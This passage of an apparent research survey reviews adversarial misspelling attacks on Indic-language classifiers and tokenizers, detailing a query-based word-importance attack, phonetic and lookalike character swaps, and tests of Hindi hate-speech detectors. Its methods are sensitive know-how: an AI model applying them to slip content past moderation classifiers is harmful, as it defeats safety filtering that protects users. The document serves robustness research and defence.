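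Ordinary BPE used 1,739 of its 32,000 merges only to attach vowel signs, which Constrained BPE does without using merges. The gains were small. Constrained BPE lowered the number of tokens per Hindi word from 1.271 to 1.250 with 8,000 merges and hardly changed it with 32,000. Changes in translation scores between Hindi and Marathi ranged from −0.4 to +1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers did not test altered text.

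*Evaluating Subword Tokenization Techniques for Bengali* (2025) describes a similar design for Bengali, which normalises the text and then starts from grapheme clusters.

Rathore, Gole and colleagues (2026), in *SuTRA*, also start from akshara-like units, and then discourage merges that run across the boundary between a root and an ending. If a pair of units occurs *f* times and crosses such a boundary χ times, its merge score is

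S = f × (1 − χ/f)^γ

A pair that occurs 100 times and crosses a boundary in 40 of those cases scores 60 when γ is 1 and 36 when γ is 2. The method starts with a high γ and lowers it during training, so it builds roots first and attaches endings later.

Unlike the others, Rathore and colleagues did test altered words: 10,000 each in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati, with artificial changes to spelling and endings. They measured the overlap between the tokens of each word before and after the change, where 1 means identical. These are the Hindi results for some of the tokenizers they compared with SuTRA, alongside the number of tokens each used per meaningful part of a word:

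| Tokenizer | Overlap | Tokens per part |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | 0.386 | 1.285 |
| WordPiece | 0.413 | 1.214 |
| SuperBPE | 0.624 | 2.517 |
| MorphTok | 0.801 | 2.601 |

They report that SuTRA almost never changed the tokens covering the root. But a tokenizer can also get high overlap by cutting words very finely. One that cut हिन्दी into single code points would share five of its six distinct tokens with हिन्दि, an overlap of 0.83, without using any knowledge of Hindi. The experiment also measured only the tokens, so it does not show whether a classifier would make fewer mistakes.

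In *AdaptTok-Indic*, Mukherjee, Nandi and Panja (2026) describe a tokenizer that learns where to cut a sequence of bytes. Their prototype has a step to protect conjuncts, but it lists only nine, five in Bengali and four in Hindi. They checked the code and found that the tokenizing function never calls this step. Yet they report that Hindi tokens per word rose from 1.38 to 1.84 when they switched it off. Switching off an unused step cannot cause that rise, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

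The prototype is unlikely to be robust because it gives each segment a number by hashing its bytes, and changing even one byte normally produces an unrelated number. Mukherjee and colleagues state that they did not evaluate robustness.

A system built on graphemes also needs software that finds them correctly. In *grapheme-kit*, Nisfer, Kavindya and colleagues (2026) found that existing libraries split certain Sinhala conjuncts at the joiner that holds them together. Software that follows Unicode's older rules splits Hindi conjuncts too.

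Even with a perfect akshara tokenizer, changing न्दी to न्दि replaces the whole token, and the token numbers don't show that the two aksharas share both consonants. With 33 consonants and 12 vowel choices (11 signs and the built-in vowel), there are also 33 × 33 × 12 = 13,068 possible aksharas with two-consonant clusters alone. Most are rare or never occur, so an attacker who swaps the consonants of a conjunct will often produce one of those.

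### Does broken tokenization cause the errors?

Small edits to Indic text change its tokens a great deal, and Ghosh and colleagues showed that they also make classifiers err. The claim that the token changes cause the errors is mostly inference. A direct test would train the same classifier with different tokenizers and attack each version with the same edits. The MorphTok, SuTRA and AdaptTok-Indic papers do not include such a test.

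Two versions of the explanation predict opposite results. One is that Indic text does badly because tokenizers already cut it too finely. The other comes from *TokSuite*, which found that smaller pieces stayed more consistent under noise. Tokenizers with whole-word tokens tended to be more vulnerable because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

Ghosh and colleagues' results fit the second version somewhat better. They found Dravidian languages such as Malayalam the most resistant to their attacks, and in Pramod's measurements of MuRIL, every Dravidian script needs more tokens per word than any northern Indian script. But Ghosh and colleagues drew their conclusion from a different model, IndicBERT, and their explanation is simpler. They suggest that one changed character matters less in Dravidian languages because the words are longer. The Malayalam words in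 their sentiment data averaged about 8.8 characters, compared with 4.2 for Hindi words.

MuRIL splits Devanagari words into about half as many tokens as mBERT does, yet both models kept slightly less than a quarter of their original accuracy under the sound-based attack on sentiment classification. MuRIL's better Indic vocabulary did not protect it, but this comparison doesn't rule out an effect of tokenization because the models' training data also differ.

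A model can apparently also learn to handle broken tokens if it is trained on enough of them. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, adding character noise to the training text reduced a measure of the disruption such noise causes from 0.30 to 0.17.

Some errors occur without broken tokens. काम and कम are both common words, and a tokenizer may well have a single token for each. If an attacker changes one to the other, the tokenizer still works correctly, but the classifier receives a different word.

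## Attacks measured on Indic-language classifiers

Ghosh and colleagues have published the most detailed measurements of such attacks. They attacked four language models in 12 languages: Assamese, Bengali, Bodo, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. The models had three tasks:

- sentiment: decide whether a text is positive or negative
- paraphrase: decide whether two sentences mean the same
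- inference: decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither

Besides MuRIL and mBERT, they attacked IndicBERTv2, another model for Indian languages, and XLM-R, which covers about 100 languages. The newest of the four dates from 2023. All have fewer than 300 million parameters (the values that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards.

### How the attack works

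The attack is black-box, but it needs the classifier's scores as well as its labels. For each text, the program does the following:

1. Hide each word in turn and measure how much the classifier's answer changes.
2. Take the most important word and build a pool of candidate spellings, each with one character altered.
3. Try each candidate in the text. If one changes the label, use it and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most reduces the score of the original label.
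4. Go on to the next most important word, leaving the earlier changes in place.

The first step uses a formula. Let W be the text and Wᵢ the same text with word i hidden. Let p(y, W) be the probability that the classifier gives to label y for W. If y is its label for the full text and z its label once the word is hidden, the importance of the word is

I = p(y, W) − p(y, Wᵢ), if z = y

I = p(y, W) − p(y, Wᵢ) + p(z, Wᵢ) − p(z, W), if z ≠ y

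In an example with invented probabilities, the classifier assigns the Hindi sentence यह अब तक की सबसे बेकार बुक है ("This is the worst book ever") a probability of 0.9 for negative and 0.1 for positive. Hiding बेकार ("useless") changes these to 0.3 and 0.7, so the label becomes positive. The word's importance is the sum of the two changes, (0.9 − 0.3) + (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2. If hiding सबसे ("most") lowers the negative probability only to 0.8, the label stays negative and the word's importance is just the drop of 0.1. The program therefore attacks बेकार first.

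In one example from the study, replacing ब with the similar-looking व changed बेकार to वेकार, and the classifier's prediction for the sentence switched from negative, with 99.35% confidence, to positive, with 87.95% confidence.

The researchers ran the attack with three kinds of candidate pool: the sound-based changes described earlier (which they call "phonetic"), the appearance-based changes (which they call "orthographic"), and the random changes.

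Ghosh and colleagues adapted English attacks that skip very common words like "the". The adapted attacks do not skip such words, because reliable lists of them do not exist for all these languages and because the models turned out to depend on these words. Ghosh and colleagues also required an altered text to score at least 0.6 on automatic measures of similarity to the original.

Hindi texts in the sentiment test averaged 30 words, and the phonetic attack needed about 48 queries per text. Anyone with access to the classifier's scores could easily make that many queries. An ordinary platform user can't see the scores and would need a different way to choose which words to change.

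### Results by model

The table gives accuracy on the sentiment task, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Before | After random changes | After phonetic changes | After orthographic changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERTv2 | 0.937 | 0.194 | 0.276 | 0.462 |
| MuRIL | 0.855 | 0.101 | 0.189 | 0.234 |
| XLM-R | 0.814 | 0.176 | 0.237 | 0.373 |
| mBERT | 0.636 | 0.082 | 0.150 | 0.208 |

Every accuracy figure after an attack is below 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss. Accuracy can fall this low because the attacker keeps editing a text until the model gets it wrong. In a small sample of the altered texts, native speakers still gave most their original label.

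IndicBERTv2 was the most accurate model both before and after each attack. Fooling it also required altering more of the text. The phonetic attack changed 17.8% of words for IndicBERTv2, compared with 12.3% for MuRIL and 7.7% for mBERT. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers calculated the averages. Hiding every word takes one query per word, so a text of about 24 words should need about 24 queries for that step alone, but the orthographic attack on mBERT averaged 18. Texts that a model already misclassified were probably counted as needing few or no queries, which would lower the averages for weak models.

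Ghosh and colleagues also tested a version of XLM-R with twice as many parameters and concluded that larger models are more robust. The phonetic attack reduced its accuracy from 0.908 to 0.293, while the smaller version's accuracy fell to 0.237. The larger model kept only a slightly higher share of its original accuracy under this attack (32%, compared with 29%), and it kept a lower share under the random attack (20%, compared with 22%). The stronger evidence for their conclusion is that the phonetic attack altered 18.0% of words to fool the larger model and 10.3% to fool the smaller one.

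On the inference task, IndicBERTv2 scored 0.714 before the attack. Phonetic changes to the first sentence reduced this to 0.268, and changes to the second sentence reduced it to 0.183. The second sentence is usually much shorter, so each word probably carries more of the information needed to classify the pair. In one Bengali pair, the second sentence, "He never admitted that he was wrong", follows from the first. The attacker changed two words of the first sentence, replacing ক with খ in কখনো ("ever") and short i with long i in করেনি ("did not do"). IndicBERTv2 then classified the pair as a contradiction.

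The paraphrase results are harder to interpret because the models could barely do the task before the attack. IndicBERTv2 scored 0.498 in both Hindi and Bengali, about the same as guessing. Phonetic changes to the first sentence reduced its Hindi accuracy to 0.083. This shows that its answers were easy to flip, but not that it lost much real ability to recognize paraphrases.

### Changing only vowels or only consonants

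Ghosh and colleagues also ran separate vowel and consonant attacks on IndicBERTv2 for the sentiment task. These attacks come closest in the study to measuring the effect of vowel-sign changes.

| Language | Before | Phonetic, vowels only | Phonetic, consonants only | Random, vowels only | Random, consonants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 0.931 | 0.413 | 0.371 | 0.359 | 0.200 |
| Bengali | 0.955 | 0.456 | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.217 |
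| Bodo | 0.859 | 0.194 | 0.239 | 0.174 | 0.154 |
| Gujarati | 0.943 | 0.521 | 0.431 | 0.462 | 0.203 |
| Hindi | 0.958 | 0.486 | 0.376 | 0.417 | 0.219 |
| Kannada | 0.938 | 0.504 | 0.462 | 0.464 | 0.279 |
| Malayalam | 0.939 | 0.517 | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.291 |
| Marathi | 0.947 | 0.496 | 0.401 | 0.396 | 0.234 |
| Odia | 0.933 | 0.461 | 0.371 | 0.435 | 0.218 |
| Punjabi | 0.951 | 0.469 | 0.411 | 0.392 | 0.205 |
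| Tamil | 0.948 | 0.346 | 0.922 | 0.318 | 0.235 |
| Telugu | 0.948 | 0.452 | 0.419 | 0.409 | 0.286 |

Swapping short and long vowels cut accuracy roughly in half in most languages. In Hindi, it fell from 0.958 to 0.486 when about 16% of the words were changed. In Bengali, accuracy under the attack was 0.456, even though many of these edits do not change how a word sounds, since Bengali speakers pronounce short and long i alike.

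Replacing a vowel with a random one lowered accuracy by only about five points more than replacing it with its short or long partner, averaged over the 12 languages. The corresponding difference for consonants is about 17 points, excluding Tamil. The classifier thus seems to treat the wrong vowel length almost like any other wrong vowel, even though words such as दिन and दीन sound similar.

Tamil looks like an exception because phonetic changes to consonants left accuracy at 0.922, while changes to vowels reduced it to 0.346. This is because the consonant attack could alter only 2.4% of Tamil words, compared with 15.2% of Hindi words. Ghosh and colleagues listed similar-sounding consonants for Devanagari and used a program to convert the list to the other scripts, but most of the pairs have no Tamil equivalent. For example, Devanagari has separate letters for k, kh, g and gh, while Tamil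 writes all four with க.

The random attack confirms that the phonetic attack had little effect on Tamil because it could make almost no changes, not because Tamil text was resistant to consonant changes. The random attack could replace a Tamil consonant with any other, and accuracy fell to 0.235, much as in the other languages.

Ghosh and colleagues' figures show that vowel changes did more damage than consonant changes in Tamil, Bodo and Malayalam, though by only about four points in Bodo and Malayalam. They name Tamil as the only language where this happened. With random replacements, consonant changes did more damage in all 12 languages.

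### Did random changes win because there were more of them?

On the sentiment task, random changes did the most damage to every model. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the random attack having more candidates to choose from, so the result may not mean that classifiers cope better with natural misspellings than with odd ones.

Suppose each candidate for a word has a chance q of changing the label, independently of the others. With c candidates, the chance that at least one works is

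1 − (1 − q)^c

If q, the chance that a single candidate succeeds, is 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27% with three candidates and 34% with four. A larger pool therefore makes the attack stronger even if no single change in it is more harmful. Real candidates are not independent, but a larger pool still helps.

The Hindi results for IndicBERTv2 show how unequal the pools were.

| Attack on Hindi sentiment | Candidates per word | Accuracy afterwards |
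|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.75 | 0.198 |
| Phonetic | 2.73 | 0.290 |
| Random, consonants only | 2.36 | 0.219 |
| Random, vowels only | 1.36 | 0.417 |
| Orthographic | 1.08 | 0.343 |

The damage done by the random, phonetic and orthographic attacks increases with pool size, as the explanation predicts. The random-consonant and random-vowel attacks fit less well. Random consonant changes did more damage than phonetic changes despite having a smaller pool, and orthographic changes did more damage than random vowel changes. Both the number of candidates and the kind of letter changed matter, and consonants appear to matter more than vowels.

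The number of candidates also affects the comparison between models. According to Ghosh and colleagues, IndicBERTv2 and XLM-R are more resilient to orthographic changes than to phonetic ones in the sentiment task, while both kinds of change affect MuRIL and mBERT about equally. But the orthographic attack on IndicBERTv2 and XLM-R had far fewer candidates.

| Model | Phonetic candidates per Hindi word | Orthographic candidates per Hindi word | Accuracy after phonetic changes | Accuracy after orthographic changes |
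|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERTv2 | 2.73 | 1.08 | 0.290 | 0.343 |
| MuRIL | 2.75 | 1.88 | 0.181 | 0.169 |
| XLM-R | 2.68 | 1.06 | 0.148 | 0.247 |
| mBERT | 2.65 | 1.79 | 0.129 | 0.170 |

A list of similar-looking letters should offer nearly the same candidates whichever model the attacker targets, as the phonetic list does. The most likely explanation is that the researchers used a shorter list, or a different version of the program, for IndicBERTv2 and XLM-R. In the inference test, the orthographic pools were almost equal, with 1.67 to 1.70 candidates per Hindi word in the first sentence, and IndicBERTv2, MuRIL and XLM-R each kept about 44–45% of their original accuracy. The apparent resilience of IndicBERTv2 and XLM-R to orthographic changes therefore probably resulted at least partly from the smaller pool.

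A fair comparison would give each type of attack the same number of candidates per word. Even then, the ranking of attacks could depend on the language, since scripts differ in how many similar letters they have.

### Marks that the attacks do not separate

The vowel-only attack mostly changes vowel signs, because full vowel letters appear mainly at the start of words. But Ghosh and colleagues count both as vowels, so their figures do not measure the effect of changing signs alone. The attack also leaves out most of the vowel-sign changes described earlier, such as deleting or repeating a sign.

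Their study provides even less evidence on conjuncts. The orthographic attack sometimes swaps the consonants in a conjunct, as in चिन्ह for चिह्न, but the results combine these swaps with substitutions of similar-looking letters. The accuracy of 0.343 in Hindi could therefore come mainly from substitutions like ब for व. No pool includes deleting or moving a virama.

The attacks add or remove nuktas only by swapping similar letters. The Devanagari list in Ghosh and colleagues groups ड with ड़ and ङ, and ढ with ढ़. It omits ज़ and ज, and फ़ and फ, the pairs in which Hindi writers most often leave out or add the dot. Even the listed swaps may depend on encoding, since a program that looks up one code point at a time will find ड़ only if the text stores it as U+095C.

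All the attacks use visible misspellings, although a reader could easily miss some of them. None uses re-encodings, joiner characters or lookalike sequences, so the results don't measure how often switching ढ़ between its two encodings would fool the same models. Someone could measure this with the same program by replacing the candidate pool with a list of canonically equivalent sequences.

### Spelling tests for Hindi hate-speech detectors

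A few test suites check hate-speech detectors on deliberately misspelled posts. *HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) contains 5,884 short test cases in or based on Hindi, most of them made by inserting the names of ten groups into templates. The suite has five tests of spelling and spacing in Devanagari: swapped characters, missing characters, missing spaces, added spaces and "leet" spellings, which replace letters with digits or symbols.

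The systems tested were two versions of mBERT, trained on different collections of Hindi posts, and Perspective, Google's moderation tool. Two of the misspelling tests have normally spelled counterparts with the same number of cases and matching example sentences. The table shows the percentage of hateful posts that each system caught.

| Test | Cases | mBERT, HASOC data | mBERT, CONSTRAINT data | Perspective |
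|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of hatred, normal spelling | 170 | 73.5 | 53.5 | 71.2 |
| The same with swapped characters | 170 | 73.5 | 44.1 | 43.5 |
| Insulting descriptions, normal spelling | 190 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| The same with missing characters | 190 | 65.3 | 67.9 | 42.1 |

Perspective lost about 28 points in both comparisons. The first version of mBERT lost almost nothing, but this doesn't show that it could handle misspelled Hindi, because it labelled only 33% of the harmless posts correctly and labelled most neutral sentences about the ten groups as hateful. A classifier that relies on a group's name will give the same label when a different word in the sentence is misspelled.

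These tests do not isolate vowel signs or conjuncts either. In the swapped-character example, नफरत ("hatred") becomes नरफत, an exchange of two plain consonants that would work much the same way in English. In the missing-character example, प्रतिकारक becomes प्रतिकक, which removes both a vowel sign and a consonant. If a system misses the post, there is no way to tell which deletion caused the error.

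If Das and colleagues filled each template with all ten groups, the 170 statements of hatred come from only 17 templates, and a few misspelled words could account for most of Perspective's drop. Their Perspective results also apply only to the system as it was in December 2021 and to its "toxicity" score, which covers more than hate speech.

The suite's example sentences include both नफरत and नफ़रत, two common spellings of "hatred" that differ by one dot, the nukta, but they appear in different templates. Putting both spellings into the same sentence would be an easy way to measure the effect of the nukta alone.

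*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), a second suite, covers ten languages, including Hindi. Its Hindi is in Latin letters, so its tests of swapped and missing characters do not cover Devanagari marks. For Arabic, the suite tests accepted alternative spellings in Arabic script. A Hindi equivalent could compare हिन्दी with हिंदी or गर्मी with गरमी, where any change in the label would clearly be the classifier's mistake.

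### Generative models and ordinary typing errors

Ghosh and colleagues attacked models that produce a label directly. Newer systems often use generative models, which write their answer as text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 generative models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*.

The program MulTypo imitates typing slips on each language's keyboard layout. It makes four kinds of error: replacing a character with a neighbouring key, inserting an extra character, deleting one, or swapping two characters typed with different hands. It picks words at random, favouring longer ones, and leaves numbers unchanged. A rate of 10% means one typing error for every ten words. Unlike an attacker, the program never checks whether an error has caused the model to make a mistake.

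The table gives average scores on several kinds of task, including inference, reading questions, mathematics and translation.

| Model family | Language | Without errors | With 10% errors | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Hindi | 45.6 | 41.3 | 9.4% |
| Gemma | Bengali | 47.3 | 42.3 | 10.6% |
| Gemma | English | 56.4 | 57.5 | none (2.0% gain) |
| Qwen | Hindi | 41.0 | 36.9 | 10.0% |
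| Qwen | Bengali | 38.3 | 31.6 | 17.5% |
| Qwen | English | 62.3 | 58.8 | 5.6% |
| OLMo | Hindi | 26.9 | 24.6 | 8.6% |
| OLMo | Bengali | 20.3 | 19.1 | 5.9% |
| OLMo | English | 57.5 | 55.8 | 3.0% |

Hindi and Bengali lost more than English in all three families. The tasks differ somewhat between languages, and English showed a gain when errors were added, which suggests that differences of a point or two are partly chance. Still, the larger gaps are probably real. Zhao and colleagues attribute them to how much text in each language and script the models were trained on. Russian complicates this explanation a little, because it has plenty of training data but lost 11.9% with Gemma, more than Hindi or Bengali.

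It is unclear how many of the errors affected vowel signs or viramas, and Zhao and colleagues do not report results by character type. On InScript, the standard keyboard for Indian scripts, the left hand types vowel signs and the right hand types most consonants. If MulTypo used that layout, its rule of swapping characters typed with different hands would often put a vowel sign before its consonant. This error has no close equivalent in English, and some software would mark it with a dotted circle.

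Typing errors had little effect on inference, the task closest to Ghosh and colleagues' experiments. At an error rate of 10%, Qwen's score averaged over languages hardly changed. The phonetic attack on IndicBERTv2 reduced accuracy from 0.714 to 0.268 by changing about 9% of the words in the first sentence. The comparison is rough because the models and test data differ, but it suggests that attacks do far more harm than the same amount of careless typing, mostly because they select which words and letters to change.

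Zhao and colleagues also provide a fairer test of whether natural errors are easier to handle than random ones. They compared MulTypo with a simpler program that made the same four kinds of error but ignored the keyboard. Both programs added errors at the same rate and neither searched for the most harmful ones, so the size of a candidate pool could not affect the result. These are the scores of a Gemma model with four billion parameters, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi:

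| Task and error rate | Errors that ignore the keyboard | Keyboard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 10% | 56.3 | 55.8 |
| Inference, 40% | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| Inference, 70% | 40.7 | 43.2 |
| Mathematics, 10% | 46.9 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics, 40% | 26.0 | 42.7 |
| Mathematics, 70% | 12.0 | 38.8 |

In mathematics, the model handled keyboard errors much better than the other kind, perhaps because its training data contained similar ones. In inference, the two kinds had nearly the same effect until most of the text was damaged. So for classification at realistic error rates, little suggests that natural misspellings do less harm. This makes it more plausible that random changes did better in Ghosh and colleagues' attacks largely because they came from a bigger pool.

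### Bengali errors that include conjuncts

In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) tested event detection using errors designed specifically for Bengali. In this task, a model finds the word that reports an event, such as an arrest or a flood, and assigns it to one of 40 types. This is a stricter test than sentiment classification because the model has to label particular words.

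Their errors came from a program that Sifat and colleagues developed from common Bengali typing habits (*Synthetic Error Dataset Generation Mimicking Bengali Writing Pattern*, 2020). The program identifies a conjunct by the virama between two letters and has specific rules for 170 common conjuncts. It also produces neighbouring-key errors, extra characters and sound-based replacements.

Sijan and colleagues altered 10%, 20%, 30% and then 40% of the words in 816 news sentences. Each level kept the errors from the one before, so any further loss must come from the added errors and not from a different selection of words. They compared two kinds of model:

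- BanglaBERT and XLM-R, which label each word directly
- Llama 3 and Gemma 3, generative models that write out the events they find

BanglaBERT and XLM-R did better than Llama 3 and Gemma 3 on clean text but lost much more accuracy as the errors increased, especially when the errors fell on the word that reported the event. Models sometimes missed an event even when only the words around that word had changed.

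Sijan and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the models, but size could also be part of the reason. Their smallest generative model, with about a billion parameters, is larger than their largest direct-labelling model, with 550 million. They also found that larger generative models resisted errors better than smaller ones. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models of equal size with similar training data.

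This is the only one of these tests with special rules for conjuncts, but it mixes conjunct errors with other types. A drop in accuracy at the 20% level could come from broken conjuncts, wrong vowels or neighbouring-key typos. The program generates each type by a separate rule, so a researcher could run the rules one at a time and measure the effect of conjunct errors alone.

Other recent work on Bengali deals with different changes. *Robustness of LLMs to Transliteration Perturbations in Bangla* (Haider, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) replaces Bengali words and sentences with versions in Latin letters, which removes the Bengali marks. *destroR* (2025) combines attacks on Bengali models with a defence against those attacks.

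The generative models in these tests are also small. The largest that Zhao and colleagues used has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. In the Gemma family, the relative loss from a 10% error rate fell from 9.9% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest, averaged over tasks and languages. The best current models probably lose less than that to ordinary typing errors. None of the tests on generative models included a search for the most damaging vowel sign to change in an Indic script, so they don't show how the best models would cope with an attacker who does this.

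## Whether altered text stays legible and keeps its meaning

An attack on a classifier works only if people can still read the altered text. Researchers usually call such text "legible", but the word can mean three different things:

- Readers do not notice the change.
- Readers recover the word the writer meant.
- Readers give the text the same label as the original.

Some changes meet all three standards and others only one or two. The answers for दीन and चिन्ह below are estimates, not measurements.

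| Change | Unnoticed? | Word recovered? | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| दिन ("day") → दीन ("poor") | sometimes, by a hurried reader | usually, from context | usually, unless the label depends on that word |
| चिह्न ("sign") → चिन्ह | by many readers, because the misspelling is so common | yes | yes |
| ढ़ in बाढ़ ("flood"), re-encoded | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose a product review reads पहले दिन ही टूट गया ("it broke on the very first day"). If दीन replaces दिन ("day"), the intended word is still obvious because it follows पहले ("first"), and the review is negative either way.

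An edit can also leave text legible but change its meaning without readers noticing. उसने काम किया means "she did the work". Removing the long a sign gives उसने कम किया, "she reduced it", which is also a normal sentence, so a reader has no reason to suspect an error.

Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, use the second standard, under which text is legible if a literate person can decipher the altered words. They showed people pairs of altered English words without the originals and asked which, if either, was more legible. They left out words of fewer than four letters because someone who sees "ban" will call it legible even if the original was "man". This exclusion would work less well in Hindi, where words are short (about four code points on average in the sentiment data used by Ghosh and colleagues) and changing one vowel sign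 often produces another word.

Seth and colleagues also found that the amount of change predicts legibility poorly. A model that used only the share of letters replaced and how distant the replacements were classified 68% of test words correctly. Their best model, which received pictures of the words, reached 87%. They tested words without context, so people could probably read more of them in real sentences.

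### How native speakers judged the attacked sentences

Ghosh and colleagues tested the third standard on sentiment texts in Hindi and Bengali. For each language, they randomly selected 50 sentences and altered them with an attack on IndicBERTv2. Three university-educated native speakers labelled the altered sentences as positive or negative, and the majority decided each label. The speakers also rated each sentence's grammar, apparently out of 5, and its similarity in meaning to the original, apparently out of 1.

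| Language and attack | Correct labels, original | Correct labels, altered | Grammar, original | Grammar, altered | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, phonetic | 0.94 | 0.90 | 4.61 | 4.28 | 0.887 |
| Hindi, orthographic | 0.98 | 0.86 | 4.63 | 3.84 | 0.843 |
| Hindi, random | 0.94 | 0.86 | 4.58 | 3.41 | 0.789 |
| Bengali, phonetic | 0.91 | 0.82 | 4.16 | 3.90 | 0.860 |
| Bengali, orthographic | 0.94 | 0.80 | 4.25 | 3.72 | 0.848 |
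| Bengali, random | 0.98 | 0.68 | 4.28 | 3.38 | 0.797 |

Most altered sentences kept their label, but the losses are large enough to matter. In the orthographic test, the number of correctly labelled sentences fell from 49 to 43 in Hindi and from 47 to 40 in Bengali. These are small samples, and even the scores for unaltered Bengali text range from 0.91 to 0.98. (With 50 sentences and majority labels, 0.91 is an impossible score, so the number of sentences must have differed in at least one test.)

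If the classifier mislabels 66% of altered texts and people mislabel 14%, at least 52% fooled the classifier but not people. This estimate assumes that the 50 sentences represent the whole test set.

| Language and attack | Classifier wrong | People wrong | Minimum that fooled only the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, phonetic | 71% | 10% | 61% |
| Hindi, orthographic | 66% | 14% | 52% |
| Hindi, random | 80% | 14% | 66% |
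| Bengali, phonetic | 74% | 18% | 56% |
| Bengali, orthographic | 56% | 20% | 36% |
| Bengali, random | 82% | 32% | 50% |

The minimums include the 4–5% of texts that the classifier got wrong before any attack. Even so, people's mistakes explain less than half of the classifier's errors. In Bengali, the random attack fooled the classifier most often, but it also misled people most often, so the phonetic attack has the higher minimum. The six-point difference is only three sentences in the human test.

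### Phonetic changes judged by ear

The phonetic scores do not measure whether people can read the altered text, because Ghosh and colleagues played the evaluators audio of those sentences. They gave the evaluators written text for the orthographic changes and do not say which form they used for the random ones.

A recording can hide the change being tested. Listeners can't tell Bengali দিন from দীন, and usually can't tell a long vowel from a short one at the end of a Hindi word, but readers see the wrong sign in both cases. The reverse can also happen, because a wrong consonant may be easier to identify on the page than in a recording. This study therefore doesn't test whether text stays legible after written vowel-length changes, which include the most typical vowel-sign attacks.

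Ghosh and colleagues report that people consistently found the altered sentences hard to distinguish from the originals, but labels, grammar ratings and similarity ratings do not measure this directly. Hindi grammar scores fell from 4.63 to 3.84 after orthographic changes, which suggests that evaluators noticed something wrong. Evaluators also had to see or hear the original to rate similarity, and if they did so before labelling, the altered sentence would have been easier to understand.

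A better test would show evaluators the written sentences, with only one type of change in each, and ask about each standard separately. They could first label the text, then write the words they think the author meant, and finally mark any spelling that looked wrong. No evaluator should see both versions of a sentence before finishing.

### What automatic similarity scores miss

Human evaluation is slow, so attack programs use automatic scores to reject texts that have changed too much. Ghosh and colleagues used four:

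- LaBSE, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that a program can compare the two lists
- chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters two texts share
- BERTScore, which uses a language model to match the words of two texts
- a phonetic score, which estimates how alike they sound

They chose a threshold of 0.6 after trying several values. A stricter threshold would have made the attack less successful, and a looser one would have made the changes more obvious.

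For LaBSE, the comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If u and v are the lists for the original and altered sentences, the similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

where |u| is the square root of the sum of the squares of u's entries. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

The threshold of 0.6 is lenient for long sentences. chrF compares runs of one to six characters. Replacing one character in the middle of a 100-character sentence changes one of the 100 single characters, two of the 99 pairs, three of the 98 triples and so on, up to six of the 95 six-character runs. On average, about 3.6% of the runs no longer match, so the score is about 0.96. About 11 well-spaced replacements would bring it down to 0.6, which in Hindi could mean altering nearly half the words. The calculation is the same whether a replacement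 changes a word's meaning, as when दिन becomes दीन, or produces a harmless misspelling.

The average scores were far above 0.6 and differed little among the three attacks. The automatic scores below are averages for the Hindi sentiment test with IndicBERTv2, and the last column comes from the sample of 50 sentences.

| Changes to Hindi text | LaBSE | chrF | BERTScore | Similarity rated by people |
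|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic | 0.921 | 0.852 | 0.954 | 0.887 |
| Orthographic | 0.918 | 0.854 | 0.952 | 0.843 |
| Random | 0.918 | 0.860 | 0.951 | 0.789 |

Human raters scored random changes about 0.1 lower than phonetic ones. The automatic scores differ by less than 0.01, and random changes score highest on chrF.

LaBSE and BERTScore rely on language models, so a changed mark may distort their scores. If the model splits हिनदी into unfamiliar tokens, it may give a low score to a sentence that any Hindi reader understands. It may also give a high score to a sentence in which the change has produced a different real word. Discarding low-scoring texts could therefore remove some of the best attacks and keep some that change the meaning.

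The phonetic score avoids this problem but does not fit Bengali speech. Bengali vowel swaps averaged 0.927 and consonant swaps 0.971, although the attacks altered similar shares of words. Bengali speakers would probably judge the vowel swaps closer in sound to the original, since many of them don't change the pronunciation. The score comes from a software library for Indian languages in general, which may explain the poor fit.

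### TSCheater and pictures of syllables

Another approach is to compare images of the text. *TSCheater* (2024) describes an attack on text in Tibetan, another abugida descended from Brahmi. The researchers rendered 18,833 Tibetan syllables as images, scored how similar they looked, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.8. The attack replaces syllables in a text with these lookalikes.

One measure of visual similarity, which Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, list among the possible checks for such attacks, is the normalised cross-correlation coefficient. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in two images, and ā and b̄ are the average brightness of each image, the score is

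r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Identical images score 1. Two black-and-white images of 100 pixels, each with 50 black pixels, score 0.8 if they differ at ten positions.

The attack had eight targets: four language models, each trained once to sort news titles into 12 subjects and once to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative. The table compares the attack with two earlier ones by the same group. TSAttacker replaces syllables with others that a model represents with similar numbers, and TSTricker uses a language model to find replacements that suit the context.

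| Attack | Fall in accuracy, news titles | Fall in accuracy, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 34–36 points | 16–27 points |
| TSTricker | 51–57 points | 29–51 points |
| TSCheater | 47–57 points | 28–45 points |

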